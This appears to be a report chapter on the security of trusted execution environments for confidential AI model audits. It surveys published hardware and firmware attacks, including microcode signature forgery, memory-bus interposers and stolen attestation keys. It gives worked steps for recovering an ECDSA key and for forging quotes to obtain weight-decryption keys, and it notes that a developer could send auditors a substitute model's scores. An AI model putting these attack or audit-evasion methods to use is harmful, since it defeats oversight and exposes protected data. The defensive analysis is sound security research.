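AMD released a microcode update against CacheWarp (CVE-2023-20592) for third-generation EPYC chips in November 2023 and expected no loss of speed. It found no sign of the flaw in the fourth generation. It did not fix the first two generations because it had never claimed that their versions of SEV protected memory integrity. CacheWarp does not work on Intel's SGX or TDX, because Intel's processors disable the INVD instruction whenever SGX is on, and TDX relies on SGX.

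### Malicious interrupts in SEV-SNP and TDX

An interrupt makes a processor pause its current work and run code called a handler. Hypervisors have to deliver interrupts to virtual machines, for instance to announce that a network packet has arrived. In *Heckler*, Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues (2024) found that a malicious hypervisor could also deliver interrupts that should never come from outside, and that the handlers for these interrupts changed the state of programs inside the enclave.

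Interrupt number 0x80 is the most useful to an attacker. Old 32-bit Linux programs use it to request a service from the operating system. The handler reads the requested service's number from a processor register called EAX and puts its result in the same register, where ordinary functions also return their results. If the hypervisor injects the interrupt just after a password check has returned "no", the handler can overwrite that result with a value that the login program treats as "yes". The conference presentation of *Heckler* (2024) lists successful attacks on OpenSSH logins and on sudo.

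Another form of the attack works only on AMD, because TDX hardware blocks the interrupts it needs. The hypervisor injects an interrupt that Linux takes for an arithmetic error, such as a division by zero. If the program has its own code for handling such errors, the attacker can choose when that code runs. OSV's *CVE-2024-25743* (2024) records this form for SEV-ES and SEV-SNP. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-25742* describes a related weakness in which Linux did not check that a legitimate event had caused an exception that SEV-SNP machines use to communicate with the hypervisor.

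The main fixes belong in the operating system that runs inside the enclave. According to the researchers' website, Ahoi Attacks, Linux on TDX now checks whether interrupt 0x80 came from outside, and users of SEV-SNP should turn off support for 32-bit programs. An audit can easily do without such programs, and the developer and auditor can turn off support without waiting for the host. They can confirm the change through the measurement if it covers the kernel and its settings. The arithmetic-error attack still had no fix on SEV-SNP when the researchers presented their work in 2024.

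### A weak signature check on AMD microcode

Microcode is a processor's internal program, which determines how its more complex instructions behave. AMD fixes mistakes in its chips with microcode patches, which a processor should accept only if AMD has signed them. In September 2024, researchers at Google told AMD that they could make its processors accept patches that the researchers had written. They called the vulnerability EntrySign.

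To check a signature, the processor first condenses the patch into a short value, and AMD's signature covers that value. The method therefore has to be a secure hash function, for which nobody can find two inputs with the same result. AMD used CMAC, which is a message authentication code and protects only against people who do not know its key. In outline, CMAC divides the data into blocks M₁, M₂ and so on and computes a chain of values:

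Cᵢ = E(Mᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁)

Here E is encryption under the key and ⊕ is again exclusive-or. An attacker with the key can write a different patch, compute its chain up to C′ᵢ₋₁, and choose the next block like this:

M′ᵢ = Mᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ C′ᵢ₋₁

The input to the next encryption, M′ᵢ ⊕ C′ᵢ₋₁, is then the same as in AMD's patch, so the encryption gives the same result. If the remaining blocks also match, both patches produce the same final value, and AMD's signature is valid for both.

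Every processor has to contain the key to perform this check, so extracting it from one chip would have been enough. Google's researchers had an easier time because they recognised the key on an old Zen 1 chip as an example printed in a publication by NIST, the American standards institute. AMD kept using that key until at least Zen 4. The researchers also produced public keys that passed for AMD's own, according to Google's explanation, which Solar Designer (2025) quotes in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, a post on a security mailing list.

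Google's published demonstration is deliberately harmless. It makes the processor's random-number instruction always return 4, but marks the number as invalid so that correctly written software will reject it. Google did not publish an attack that steals data from an enclave, but according to its advisory, included in an earlier post by Solar Designer, an attacker could use the flaw to compromise SEV-SNP. That seems right, since it is hard to see what an enclave could protect on a processor whose instructions the host has rewritten. The attacker needs administrator rights outside the virtual machine, which the host already has.

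AMD rates the flaw, CVE-2024-56161, 7.2 out of 10 for severity. The fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. New firmware for AMD's security co-processor installs this stronger check before the main processor cores can load a patch. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) warns that an operating-system update cannot complete the fix, which requires a new BIOS from the machine's manufacturer.

### How AMD's processors set up SEV-SNP

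SEV-SNP's reverse map table records which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and the processor checks it to stop the hypervisor from writing to an enclave's pages. The table is itself stored in memory and needs the same protection, but it is not fully protected until it has been set up. *RMPocalypse* (2025), by researchers at ETH Zurich, exploits this gap on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors, where the ordinary cores can still write to parts of the table while the security co-processor is setting it up.

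Corrupting one entry defeated SEV-SNP and let the researchers forge an attestation, turn on debugging for a protected machine, insert their own code, or restore old contents of the machine's registers. The Hacker News (2025) reported a success rate of 100%. Yet AMD rated the severity of the flaw, CVE-2025-0033, at only 5.9, and SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* gives 6.0. Such scores are lower when an attack requires administrator rights, because ordinary intruders rarely have them. An enclave's host always has them, so these scores understate how serious enclave flaws are.

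*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) attacks the same setup process through AMD's Infinity Fabric, which routes data between the parts of the processor. Software on the host can redirect some of that traffic, which causes the co-processor to set up SEV-SNP incorrectly. The attacker can then read and write the victim's memory at will and forge attestation reports. For an audit, this is worse than CacheWarp because the host can read the weights directly from the virtual machine's memory, without having to find a useful write to cancel.

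Unmitigated Risk lists another flaw from January 2026, StackWarp (CVE-2025-29943), which affects Zen 1 through Zen 5. The host can shift the stack pointer of an SEV-SNP machine by switching a processor setting on and off. The pointer marks where a program has stored its temporary values and return addresses, so shifting it can send the program to the wrong code, as cancelled writes do in CacheWarp.

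### Patch level as a security property

Researchers found most of these flaws in AMD's chips, but Intel's TDX is not a safe default. The Heckler attack worked against both companies' products, and Intel has had to update the TDX Module to counter single-stepping. With either company's chips, the security of an audit depends on how quickly the company fixes a flaw and how quickly the host installs the fix.

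Chip makers have taken months to fix these flaws. Intel took six months to release updates after receiving the Plundervolt report, and AMD took nearly seven for CacheWarp. The ETH Zurich researchers reported RMPocalypse in February 2025, and it became public in October. For EntrySign, AMD had a fix for customers after 83 days, and Google waited another 48 days before announcing the flaw. The computer maker ASUS had already mentioned the fix briefly on a download page in January 2025. Zen 5 fared worst because AMD added it to the list of affected chips only in April and scheduled the server update for that month, although Google's tools for writing microcode had been public since early March.

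Once a fix exists, the developer can check that it is installed without trusting the host, because an AMD attestation report contains version numbers for the security firmware and the microcode. AMD told customers with third-generation EPYC chips to require at least version 0x14 of the SEV-SNP firmware for CacheWarp, and at least 0x18 for EntrySign. A key server that still used the 2023 minimum of 0x14 would send the weights to a machine that accepts forged microcode. The microcode version needs its own minimum because, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161*, Ubuntu's package updates the SEV firmware without repairing the signature check.

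Version numbers help only if the host cannot fake them. After Plundervolt, Intel made the processor derive different attestation keys depending on whether the voltage interface was off at startup, so a machine with the interface on could not sign a report as if it were off. Attacks that forge whole reports, like RMPocalypse and FABRICKED, make the version check less reliable, because the developer reads the patch level from a report produced by the co-processor under attack.

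The developer also can't rely on the chip maker's attestation service to decide which machines to trust. SGX.Fail, a 2022 study listed in Unmitigated Risk's timeline, found that vulnerable machines still counted as trusted months after their flaws were disclosed. The developer and the auditor each need to set their own minimum version, and someone has to raise it whenever a new security bulletin appears.

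Unlike a cloud service that runs all year, an audit can be scheduled around known flaws. If the chip maker announces one, the parties can postpone the session until the host has installed the fix and the quote confirms it. They remain exposed to flaws that the host knows about and the chip maker has not yet fixed. If such a flaw comes to light after the audit, the auditor can repeat the tests on a repaired machine, but the developer cannot get back weights that somebody has already copied.

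## Physical attacks on encrypted memory

Anyone who can open the machine can bypass the host's software and attack the memory bus directly, where encryption is the enclave's main protection. In a 2024 dissertation, Wilke writes that access restrictions are meant to stop software attacks and memory encryption is meant to stop physical ones. Wilke also helped lead BadRAM, one of five attacks published between 2020 and 2025 that got around the encryption without breaking AES. The latest, TEE.fail, worked on a machine that Intel's attestation system rated as fully up to date.

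### Matching and replay

Deterministic encryption turns the same value at the same address into the same ciphertext, so someone with a probe on the memory bus can match ciphertexts. If they know a value the program wrote to an address, they can recognise it whenever it appears there again. The attack is passive, since the attacker only reads the bus traffic.

Matching works best on data that can take few values. The processor encrypts 16 bytes at a time, and 16 bytes can hold 2¹²⁸ values, far too many for a dictionary. But a variable with only 16 possible values produces only 16 ciphertexts at its address. Programs often handle a secret key in small pieces, so keys are easier to steal this way than text or model weights that the attacker cannot guess.

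A replay attack exploits the lack of a freshness check on memory. It is an active attack because the attacker has to change what the memory returns. One way to do this is aliasing, in which a protected address and an ordinary one lead to the same memory cell. The processor guards only the protected address, so the host can use the ordinary one to copy the encrypted contents and write them back later.

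### The 2020 attack on the address bus

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes the first of the five attacks. It recorded memory addresses, which the processor sends unencrypted because ordinary memory modules cannot decrypt them, and used neither matching nor replay. The target was a desktop chip with the first version of SGX, whose encryption did provide freshness and avoid repeated ciphertexts. Stronger memory encryption alone would therefore not close this channel.

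Lee and colleagues put an interposer, a small circuit board, between the memory module and its socket to record the memory addresses being accessed. The module was DDR4, which newer servers have replaced with the faster DDR5. One of the two programs they attacked was Hunspell, a spell checker that looks up each word by following a different chain of memory locations. They ran Hunspell beforehand with the same public dictionary, noted which addresses belonged to each word, and then searched their recording for those addresses. They also attacked Memcached, which keeps data in memory for quick lookup, and recovered words from emails.

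Only memory accesses that miss the processor's cache appear on the bus. At first the researchers recovered 44% of the words in a random 10,000-word document and 34% of the Memcached lookups. They then changed 290 lines of the SGX driver so that the sensitive data had to share a small part of the cache and was repeatedly evicted, which raised the figures to 96% and 82%. Ordinary prose was harder to recover because frequent words stay in the cache. The researchers recovered at most 21% of *The Wizard of Oz* until they also filled the cache from another processor core, which raised the figure to 85%. The attacks slowed the victim programs by at most 36%. The researchers had little time with the recording equipment and ran each attack only once, though the results agreed with their simulations.

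Like a spell checker, a language model's tokenizer reads memory addresses that depend on the text. A host with a bus probe could try to recover an auditor's prompts from those addresses, without the page-blocking that TDXRay needs. Lee and colleagues did not test a tokenizer.

TEE.fail cites this work for an equipment cost of around $170,000, which was the purchase price of one analyser in Lee and colleagues' market survey. Two others rented for $6,500 and $8,000 a month, which any cloud company or government could have paid. The price mainly kept out hobbyists and lone employees. Even so, companies that run services on enclaves have often responded to reports of physical attacks by saying that the attacks need expensive equipment and laboratory conditions.

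### BadRAM

A memory module contains a small chip that stores the module's size, which the computer reads at startup. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) used about $10 of equipment to overwrite that size with a larger one. The processor then uses addresses for which no memory cells exist, and the module maps them to cells that already have an address, so two addresses, called aliases, lead to the same cells.

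The attacker needs physical access to the module only once and leaves no extra device in the machine. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists two ways to carry out BadRAM without physical access: administrator rights on a machine whose modules leave the size information unlocked, and control over BIOS updates. The host of an audit may have both.

A host can defeat attestation by replaying old ciphertext. It first starts the virtual machine that the developer approved and copies the machine's encrypted measurement through an alias. It then starts a tampered machine and writes the old ciphertext over the new measurement. The security co-processor decrypts the approved measurement and signs a report that contains it. De Meulemeester and colleagues demonstrated this attack in full against SEV-SNP.

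Intel's server SGX and TDX already searched for aliases at startup and marked protected lines of memory. AMD added its own search for third- and fourth-generation EPYC chips, and SecurityWeek reported that the researchers had confirmed the fix. AMD rated the flaw, CVE-2024-21944, 5.3 out of 10. The fix needs new platform firmware as well as new SEV firmware, so requiring a minimum SEV firmware version does not guarantee that the fix is in place. A developer's key server should also check ALIAS_CHECK_COMPLETE, a separate field in AMD's attestation report that shows whether the search has finished without finding an alias.

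A search at startup misses any aliases created later. De Meulemeester and colleagues raised the possibility of such aliases as a question in their May 2025 conference slides.

### Battering RAM

Four months later, a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham showed that the doubt was justified. Their attack, Battering RAM, uses an interposer that costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. At startup the interposer passes every address through unchanged, so the search for aliases finds nothing. Later the attacker flips a switch, and the interposer "silently redirects protected addresses to attacker-controlled locations" (researchers quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). The attacker can then corrupt the encrypted memory or replay old contents.

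Intel's marker also fails against some aliases. Johnson and colleagues designed it as one bit, stored with each line's error-correction data, that records whether SGX wrote the line. Ordinary software that reads an SGX line through an alias gets a fixed value. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software wrote, the processor treats it as an attack and disables SGX. But the bit doesn't help when both addresses belong to SGX, because both lines then have the same mark. Only the search at startup rules out such aliases.

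This gap matters because attackers can run their own enclaves. Redirection only moves ciphertext, so to read the data an attacker must get the processor to decrypt it. One way is to save a victim's ciphertext, get the same address for the attacker's own enclave, and write the ciphertext back there. If the processor uses the same key for both enclaves, it will decrypt the victim's data for the attacker. Intel accepts that Battering RAM gives "arbitrary read/write access" to memory that SGX protects, and AMD acknowledges a potential loss of confidentiality and integrity on SEV-SNP machines.

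Battering RAM works only with DDR4 memory, which on the Intel side means third-generation Xeon servers. The later Xeon generations affected by TEE.fail use DDR5. A developer can rule out the published attack by refusing DDR4 machines. Newer servers still have the underlying weakness, because neither TDX nor SEV-SNP guarantees freshness on them, but an attacker would need an interposer that can redirect the faster DDR5 signals.

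### WireTap

WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, became public in October 2025, shortly after Battering RAM. It also attacks SGX on DDR4 servers, but passively. The researchers recorded ciphertext and built a dictionary matching it to plaintext. They extracted SGX attestation keys, as the Foreshadow researchers had done with software alone. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the interposers for the two attacks between $50 and $1,000, with Battering RAM's at the low end.

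The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that WireTap and Battering RAM are complementary attacks. Both exploit deterministic encryption, WireTap mainly to break confidentiality and Battering RAM mainly to break integrity.

### From matched ciphertexts to a signing key

Attestation signatures use ECDSA, the signature scheme that TDXdown also attacked. ECDSA does arithmetic with points on a curve. A starting point G and a prime number n are public, and kG means k copies of G added together. Computing kG from k is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to compute k from kG.

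The signer has a private key d. To sign a message, the signer computes the message's hash h and chooses a fresh secret number k, the nonce. One coordinate of the point kG gives a number r. The signer then computes

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n

Here k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k modulo n. The signature is the pair (r, s), and everyone who receives the message can see it. Of the numbers in the equation, only k and d are secret. Anyone who learns k can solve for d:

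d = r⁻¹(sk − h) mod n

The leak occurs while the program computes kG. Adding G to itself k times would take far too long, so the program first fills a table with the 16 points 0G, 1G, 2G, ..., 15G. It then splits k into 4-bit pieces, each a number from 0 to 15. For each piece, from the most significant to the least, the program multiplies its running total by 16 and adds the table entry for that piece. If k has 256 bits, the program makes 64 lookups.

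An attacker with a probe on the bus can proceed as follows.

1. While the program fills the table, the attacker records the 16 ciphertexts. The source code gives the order, so the attacker knows which ciphertext stands for 0G, which for 1G, and so on.
2. During a lookup, the program reads one entry. The data and the address are the same as before, so the same ciphertext crosses the bus.
3. The attacker matches it to one of the 16 recorded ciphertexts and learns 4 bits of k.
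4. After the last lookup the attacker has all of k and solves the equation for d.

An example with small numbers shows how short the remaining calculation is. Let n be 211 and let k have only 8 bits, so the program makes two lookups. The attacker matches the first to 11G and the second to 3G, which gives k = 11 × 16 + 3 = 179. Suppose the message hash h is 90 and the signature is r = 37 and s = 62. Then sk is 62 × 179 = 11,098, which leaves a remainder of 126 when divided by 211. Subtracting h gives 36. The inverse of r is 154, because 37 × 154 = 5,698, which leaves a remainder of 1. Multiplying 36 by 154 gives 5,544, which leaves a remainder of 58, so the private key d is 58. A computer does the same calculation with 256-bit numbers almost instantly.

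One signature is enough because the attacker learns every bit of the nonce k. TDXdown revealed only the first few bits of a nonce, so it needed many thousands of signatures.

Constant-time code reads all 16 entries at every lookup and keeps one, so the order of the reads doesn't reveal which one it kept. But the program still stores the chosen entry in a working variable, and the ciphertext of that variable repeats whenever the same piece of k recurs. The attacker then has to match each ciphertext to a piece of k, for example by using times when the program stores a known value at the same address.

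According to SecurityWeek, the WireTap researchers suggested several countermeasures. Encrypting the signature inside the quote would hide s, which the attacker needs to use the equation. Adding enough unpredictable data to each 16-byte block would prevent the matches. The researchers also suggested faster memory buses, which are harder to record, but later the same month researchers from the same two universities announced a successful attack on DDR5.

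### TEE.fail

Chuang and colleagues built the interposer for TEE.fail for under $1,000, using second-hand equipment not designed for DDR5. They used it on a fifth-generation Intel Xeon server and an AMD server with Zen 5 processors. As far as they know, this was the first attack on the ciphertexts of a DDR5 system.

The probe monitors only one memory channel, but Intel requires at least eight memory modules to run SGX or TDX, which with DDR5 means 16 separate channels. The researchers therefore changed the operating-system kernel to place the data they wanted on the monitored channel. They also had to force the data out of the cache and pause the enclave at the right moments, as in the page-fault attacks. The host can do all of this with its ordinary powers.

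On the Intel machine, the researchers attacked the Provisioning Certification Enclave, an SGX enclave signed by Intel. Its key certifies the keys that sign quotes, and both SGX and TDX depend on it. The researchers extracted this key from a single signing operation by matching table lookups, as in the example above. An attacker with this key can sign quotes for a computer that has no protection. Intel's attestation system gave the machine the status UpToDate, so a developer who checked the patch level would have found nothing wrong.

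The attack on the AMD machine extracted signing keys from OpenSSL inside a confidential virtual machine, even though OpenSSL's ECDSA code was constant-time. Ciphertext Hiding was available to protect the virtual machine, but it did not prevent the attack because it restricts only the hypervisor.

Another experiment, on the blockchain network Secret, comes closer to an AI audit. Secret's members run SGX enclaves that share one master key. Chuang and colleagues recorded a real member's enclave and extracted the private key it uses to receive encrypted secrets, which gave them the network's master key. They did this without using their stolen attestation key, which could have let them pass off a fake member as genuine. An audit enclave receives the key to the weights in a similar way, so protecting the attestation keys alone would not be enough. However, Secret's software is public and its keys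 stay in use for a long time, whereas an audit enclave can make a new key pair for one session. Chuang and colleagues did not try the attack on an audit.

The five attacks differ most in what they cost and in what the attacker has to control:

| Attack | Memory | Method | Equipment | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (2020) | DDR4 | Passive | $170,000 to buy, or $6,500 to $8,000 a month to rent | Interposer; administrator rights for the best results | Text from two programs in desktop SGX |
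| BadRAM (2024) | DDR4 and DDR5 | Active | About $10 | Memory module, once; administrator rights | False SEV-SNP attestation |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Active | Under $50 | Interposer; administrator rights | Reading and writing SGX memory; replay on SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Passive | Up to about $1,000 | Interposer | SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Passive | Under $1,000 | Interposer; a modified operating-system kernel | Attestation key for SGX and TDX; signing keys from SEV-SNP with Ciphertext Hiding |

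### Who could carry out these attacks

An attacker needs physical access to the motherboard, which rules out an ordinary intruder on the internet. KU Leuven says data-centre maintenance staff and governments engaged in large-scale surveillance could get this access. For TEE.fail, the attacker must also control the operating system outside the enclave. Schneier on Security quotes a report that the attack takes about three minutes, so guarding the entrance does little to stop an attacker who is allowed inside.

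The need for both physical and administrator access can protect the developer if the host gives them to different employees. A technician who replaces memory modules may have no administrator password, and an administrator may never enter the building, so in a well-run data centre two people would have to cooperate. If the host itself is the attacker, it already has both. The falling price of the attack matters a great deal for a single dishonest employee but little for a cloud company.

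TEE.fail reports no known use of its attack outside a laboratory. That is somewhat reassuring, but a victim would have trouble noticing such an attack. A passive probe changes nothing in memory, and according to KU Leuven, Battering RAM also leaves no trace.

Nobody in these experiments copied a large model from memory. A passive attacker can recognise only repeated or guessable values, and TEE.fail records only one of at least 16 memory channels. Battering RAM poses a greater risk of copying because it can read anything SGX protects on a DDR4 server. On the newer servers that an AI audit would probably use, the demonstrated danger is key theft.

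### The replies of Intel and AMD

Neither Intel nor AMD disputes the results, and both stand by their exclusion of physical attacks. Intel said it did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, for WireTap or Battering RAM. Its announcement on TEE.fail adds the fourth and fifth Xeon generations and Xeon 6 to the list of affected processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail.

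Intel says that an integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors offers additional protection against aliasing attacks like Battering RAM. The mode does not help against a passive probe, which makes no changes for the integrity checks to detect.

In practice, the line between attacks that are in scope and out of scope has been less firm. AMD fixed BadRAM, although that attack usually begins with physical access to a memory module. In December 2025 it also released fixes for a flaw in its security co-processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* says that the attack requires physical access and falls outside the threat model, but that the company chose to fix it as an extra layer of defence. New firmware could fix both flaws, but it cannot fix deterministic encryption. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the memory encryption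 engine of existing processors. A developer who wants a fix for TEE.fail will therefore have to wait for new chips.

The history of SGX strengthens the objection that customers buy enclaves to withstand physical access. Lee and colleagues write that the original SGX trusted only the processor package, treated the memory outside it as possibly compromised, and included some physical attacks in its threat model. Intel promised narrower protection for server SGX and disclosed this in a technical paper, which a buyer who knew the original version could easily have missed.

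The chip makers' exclusion of physical attacks matters more to the dispute between developer and auditor than who is to blame for the misunderstanding. A developer who refuses to put weights on a machine in a stranger's building can cite Intel's and AMD's statements without arguing that the researchers' attacks are practical. Intel advises customers to find out how well the platforms they trust are physically protected, and says that a platform's owner can use its certificates during attestation to show that it controls the machine.

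## Attestation: what a quote proves and how one can be forged

For an audit, the main danger of the 2025 physical attacks is that an attacker could steal an attestation key. The attacker could then forge a convincing quote and receive the key that decrypts the weights, without attacking the real audit enclave.

### What a valid quote proves

When a quote arrives, the recipient checks that

Verify(A, (m, v, r), σ) = true

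Here A is the public half of an attestation key, and a chain of certificates has to connect A to the chip's maker. If all of this checks out, the signature proves only that somebody used a key certified by the maker to sign this measurement after the recipient chose the random number.

The recipient wants to conclude that the agreed program is running in a real enclave and will keep its secrets. That conclusion holds only if the signing key is still secret, since otherwise anyone could have signed the quote, and if the measurement covers everything that affects what the program does. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the recipient needs an up-to-date list of approved measurements and must trust the maker's attestation service.

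The program must also be harmless, and a hash identifies a program without showing whether it is. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives the example of a user who runs an AI assistant in an enclave and confirms that the quote matches the right software. But the assistant sends every prompt to a language model on a company's servers outside the enclave, so the company reads the prompts even though the enclave works correctly.

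An ordinary quote also doesn't show where the machine is. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, said in an interview reproduced by Wombatech (2025) that a user cannot tell whether a server is "in a reputable facility or an attacker's basement". The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at Ritual, which is building a blockchain on enclaves, gives Google Cloud as an example. Google publishes the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines. Anyone can run that firmware on a TDX server at home and get a quote that looks like one from Google's data centre, because Google adds no signature of its own. The engineer had heard that Google was working on a fix.

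### The chain of attestation keys

On Intel's servers, a quote depends on keys at three levels:

1. Intel signs a certificate for the provisioning certification key, or PCK. Each PCK belongs to one processor at one patch level.
2. The Provisioning Certification Enclave, the SGX enclave that TEE.fail attacked, holds the PCK and uses it to certify an attestation key.
3. The quoting enclave, another SGX enclave written by Intel, holds the attestation key. When a program asks for a quote, the processor gives the quoting enclave a report containing the program's measurement, in a form that the quoting enclave can authenticate. The quoting enclave then signs the quote.

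The recipient follows these signatures in the opposite direction, from the quote up to Intel.

TDX relies on the same enclaves, and Chuang and colleagues call the Provisioning Certification Enclave the single source of trust for both products. An attacker who extracts the PCK from that enclave can forge TDX quotes without attacking a TDX machine.

AMD has no quoting enclave. The security co-processor signs reports with a key that it derives from a secret root seed, stored in the chip's fuses, and from the firmware's version numbers. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain the derivation. In simplified form, it starts from the root seed and applies a hash function again and again:

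S₂₅₅ = root seed, Sᵢ₋₁ = Hash(Sᵢ)

Firmware version v gets a key made from Sᵥ. Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so an attacker who breaks version 5 can compute the keys for versions 4 and below, but not the key for version 6. A customer who requires version 6 should therefore be safe from every flaw AMD has fixed since version 5.

The scheme fails if an attacker gets the root seed, and Shen and Qin extracted it from a third-generation EPYC chip using only software. They ran their own code on the co-processor by exploiting a flaw in how its firmware is decrypted. AMD had listed this flaw in 2021 without technical details. AMD had blocked code on the co-processor from reading the most sensitive fuses but had not properly blocked it from writing to them, which gave the researchers two ways to recover the seed. The attacker needs control of the host and the ability to overwrite the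 stored firmware, which the server's remote-management controller can provide.

A host with the seed can sign reports for any firmware version, including versions it has never installed. A key server that requires at least version 0x18 on these chips doesn't stop such a host, because the host can write 0x18 into the report. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on the third generation, so a developer can avoid the published attack by refusing those chips.

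### Quotes signed with a stolen key

After Chuang and colleagues stole a PCK from a fully updated Intel server, they no longer needed Intel's quoting enclave. They generated their own attestation key, certified it with the PCK, and could then sign any SGX or TDX measurement on any processor. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified as UpToDate, Intel's highest status.

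An attacker who wanted a model's weights would choose the measurements more carefully:

1. The attacker copies the measurement of the agreed audit program, which every party to the audit knows.
2. On an ordinary computer, the attacker generates a key pair and puts the public key into a quote together with the developer's random number.
3. The attacker signs the quote with the homemade attestation key and attaches Intel's genuine certificate for the stolen PCK.
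4. The developer's key server finds the right measurement, a current patch level and the right random number. It encrypts the key to the weights with the attacker's public key and sends it.

Nobody has published such an attack on an AI audit, but researchers have used the same method against a commercial key server. In *SGX.Fail*, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues studied PowerDVD, a program that plays ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC. Its maker, CyberLink, sends the discs' decryption keys only to an SGX enclave that passes attestation. The researchers used Foreshadow to extract the attestation keys from an old laptop chip, then replaced the quoting enclave with an ordinary program that signed whichever measurement they chose. They also took CyberLink's code out of its enclave and ran it unprotected. CyberLink's server accepted the forged quote and sent the keys, which the researchers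 used to play a disc on a Linux machine without SGX.

The attestation keys in that attack came from a machine that Intel already considered out of date, so CyberLink could have refused it. Refusing outdated machines would not stop TEE.fail, which took its key from a fully updated one. Software attacks have also yielded keys more than once. In *SGAxe*, researchers used a side channel to read Intel's attestation key from SGX and passed off fake enclaves as genuine.

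Chuang and colleagues tested forged quotes on services that people already use. BuilderNet, a service in the Ethereum ecosystem, relies on TDX to keep the machine's operator from seeing transactions early while it assembles them into blocks. It handles transactions worth millions of dollars a month. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. They used a test instance rather than the live service, according to the post by Ritual's engineer.

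According to the same post, the WireTap researchers used a forged SGX quote to join the test network of Secret, the blockchain whose members share a master key. A genuine member then sent them the secret from which the network derives its keys, so they did not have to record a real member's memory, which the TEE.fail researchers later did.

A forged quote can also hurt the auditor. The TEE.fail researchers told The Hacker News that they could return incorrect output while attestation still appeared to succeed. With an attestation key extracted from one of its own servers, a developer that hosts its own audit could run a better-behaved model outside any enclave, sign the expected measurement, and send the auditor that model's scores.

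### GPU reports from another machine

When an audit runs on a GPU, the recipient has to check Nvidia's report as well as the processor's quote, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes for TDX. The GPU report proves that a genuine GPU somewhere is in confidential mode. In the setup that Chuang and colleagues attacked, the report was not bound to a particular virtual machine, so they could present a report from a GPU in another computer as if it came from a GPU in their own.

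A random number chosen by the recipient doesn't stop this trick, known as a relay attack. The attacker can pass the number to a real GPU elsewhere and return its fresh report. Relaying a processor's quote is much less useful because that quote contains the enclave's public key. If an attacker relays another enclave's quote, the developer encrypts the key to the weights with that enclave's public key, and the attacker cannot decrypt it.

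The researchers demonstrated the relay on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software in TDX. They combined a forged TDX quote with a GPU report from elsewhere, without needing to steal a key from the GPU. They attacked two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, and both passed attestation while running with no enclave protection. The language-model application resembles an AI audit more closely than anything else the researchers attacked.

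The virtual machine's software can make a relay harder. Tinfoil, a company that offers private AI services, uses a small startup program that fetches the GPU's report and adds the result to the data the processor signs, according to Gloria Z. Because the measurement covers this program, the recipient can verify that it is the right one and rely on it to check the GPU in the machine it runs on. But someone with a stolen Intel key can forge the whole processor quote, including the result of the GPU check, so the fix works only while the processor's attestation keys remain secret.

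### What the measurement leaves out

An enclave can behave in a way that nobody approved even when the key is secret and the quote is genuine. This happens when something that affects the program is missing from the measurement.

The security company Trail of Bits found weaknesses of this kind when it audited WhatsApp's private processing, a system for running AI features on users' data in enclaves. Gloria Z reports that the audit heavily emphasized incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities, and that the measurement has to cover everything that affects the system's important properties, including feature flags, environment variables and the arguments passed to a program when it starts. An environment variable is a short setting that a program reads from its surroundings. On Linux, one can tell the system to load extra code into a program before it runs. If the host can set that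 variable after the measurement, the hash will still match the reviewed program while the extra code copies the program's secrets.

ACPI tables pose a similar risk. They describe the computer's hardware to the operating system, and in a virtual machine the host supplies them. They can contain small programs, which the kernel runs with permission to read and write any of the virtual machine's memory, including the encrypted part. An attack called BadAML, published in 2025, uses these programs to break into a confidential virtual machine. Ritual's engineer writes that Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on an SEV-SNP server.

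The engineer also found that Google Cloud delivers these tables through an unmeasured interface and publishes no signed reference values for them. Google signs its firmware measurements, but checking them doesn't tell a customer what the tables contain. Intel's firmware for TDX can include the tables in the measurement if the host configures it correctly. The developer and auditor should therefore find out whether their measurement covers the tables, and agree on the expected values, before either side uploads anything.

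The auditor also needs to know which model it tested. A natural solution is to hash the weights as the enclave loads them and compare the result with the hash of the model the company sells. Gloria Z warns that a badly designed scheme can give two quite different models the same hash, even though the hash function is sound. For example, the scheme may not specify the order of the numbers, so the same numbers in a different arrangement would pass. The program may also compute the hash too early. Many systems quantize weights after loading, converting them to a less precise number format, and a hash computed beforehand doesn't cover what happens during the conversion.

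Gloria Z thinks attestation is perhaps most likely to fail through gaps in the measurement. If that holds for audits, it is fairly good news, because the parties write the audit program themselves and can close many of the gaps without waiting for Intel or AMD. They can leave out optional settings, set the rest in a file that the measurement covers, and remove tools that could change the machine after it starts.

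### Trust in the maker's keys

The parties still depend on the company that created the keys, even if the measurement is complete and the server is well guarded. Anyone who holds a chip's attestation secret, or can certify a new key in the maker's name, can sign a valid quote for any measurement without owning the chip. Johnson and colleagues disclosed that Intel keeps a copy of a root key from each processor.

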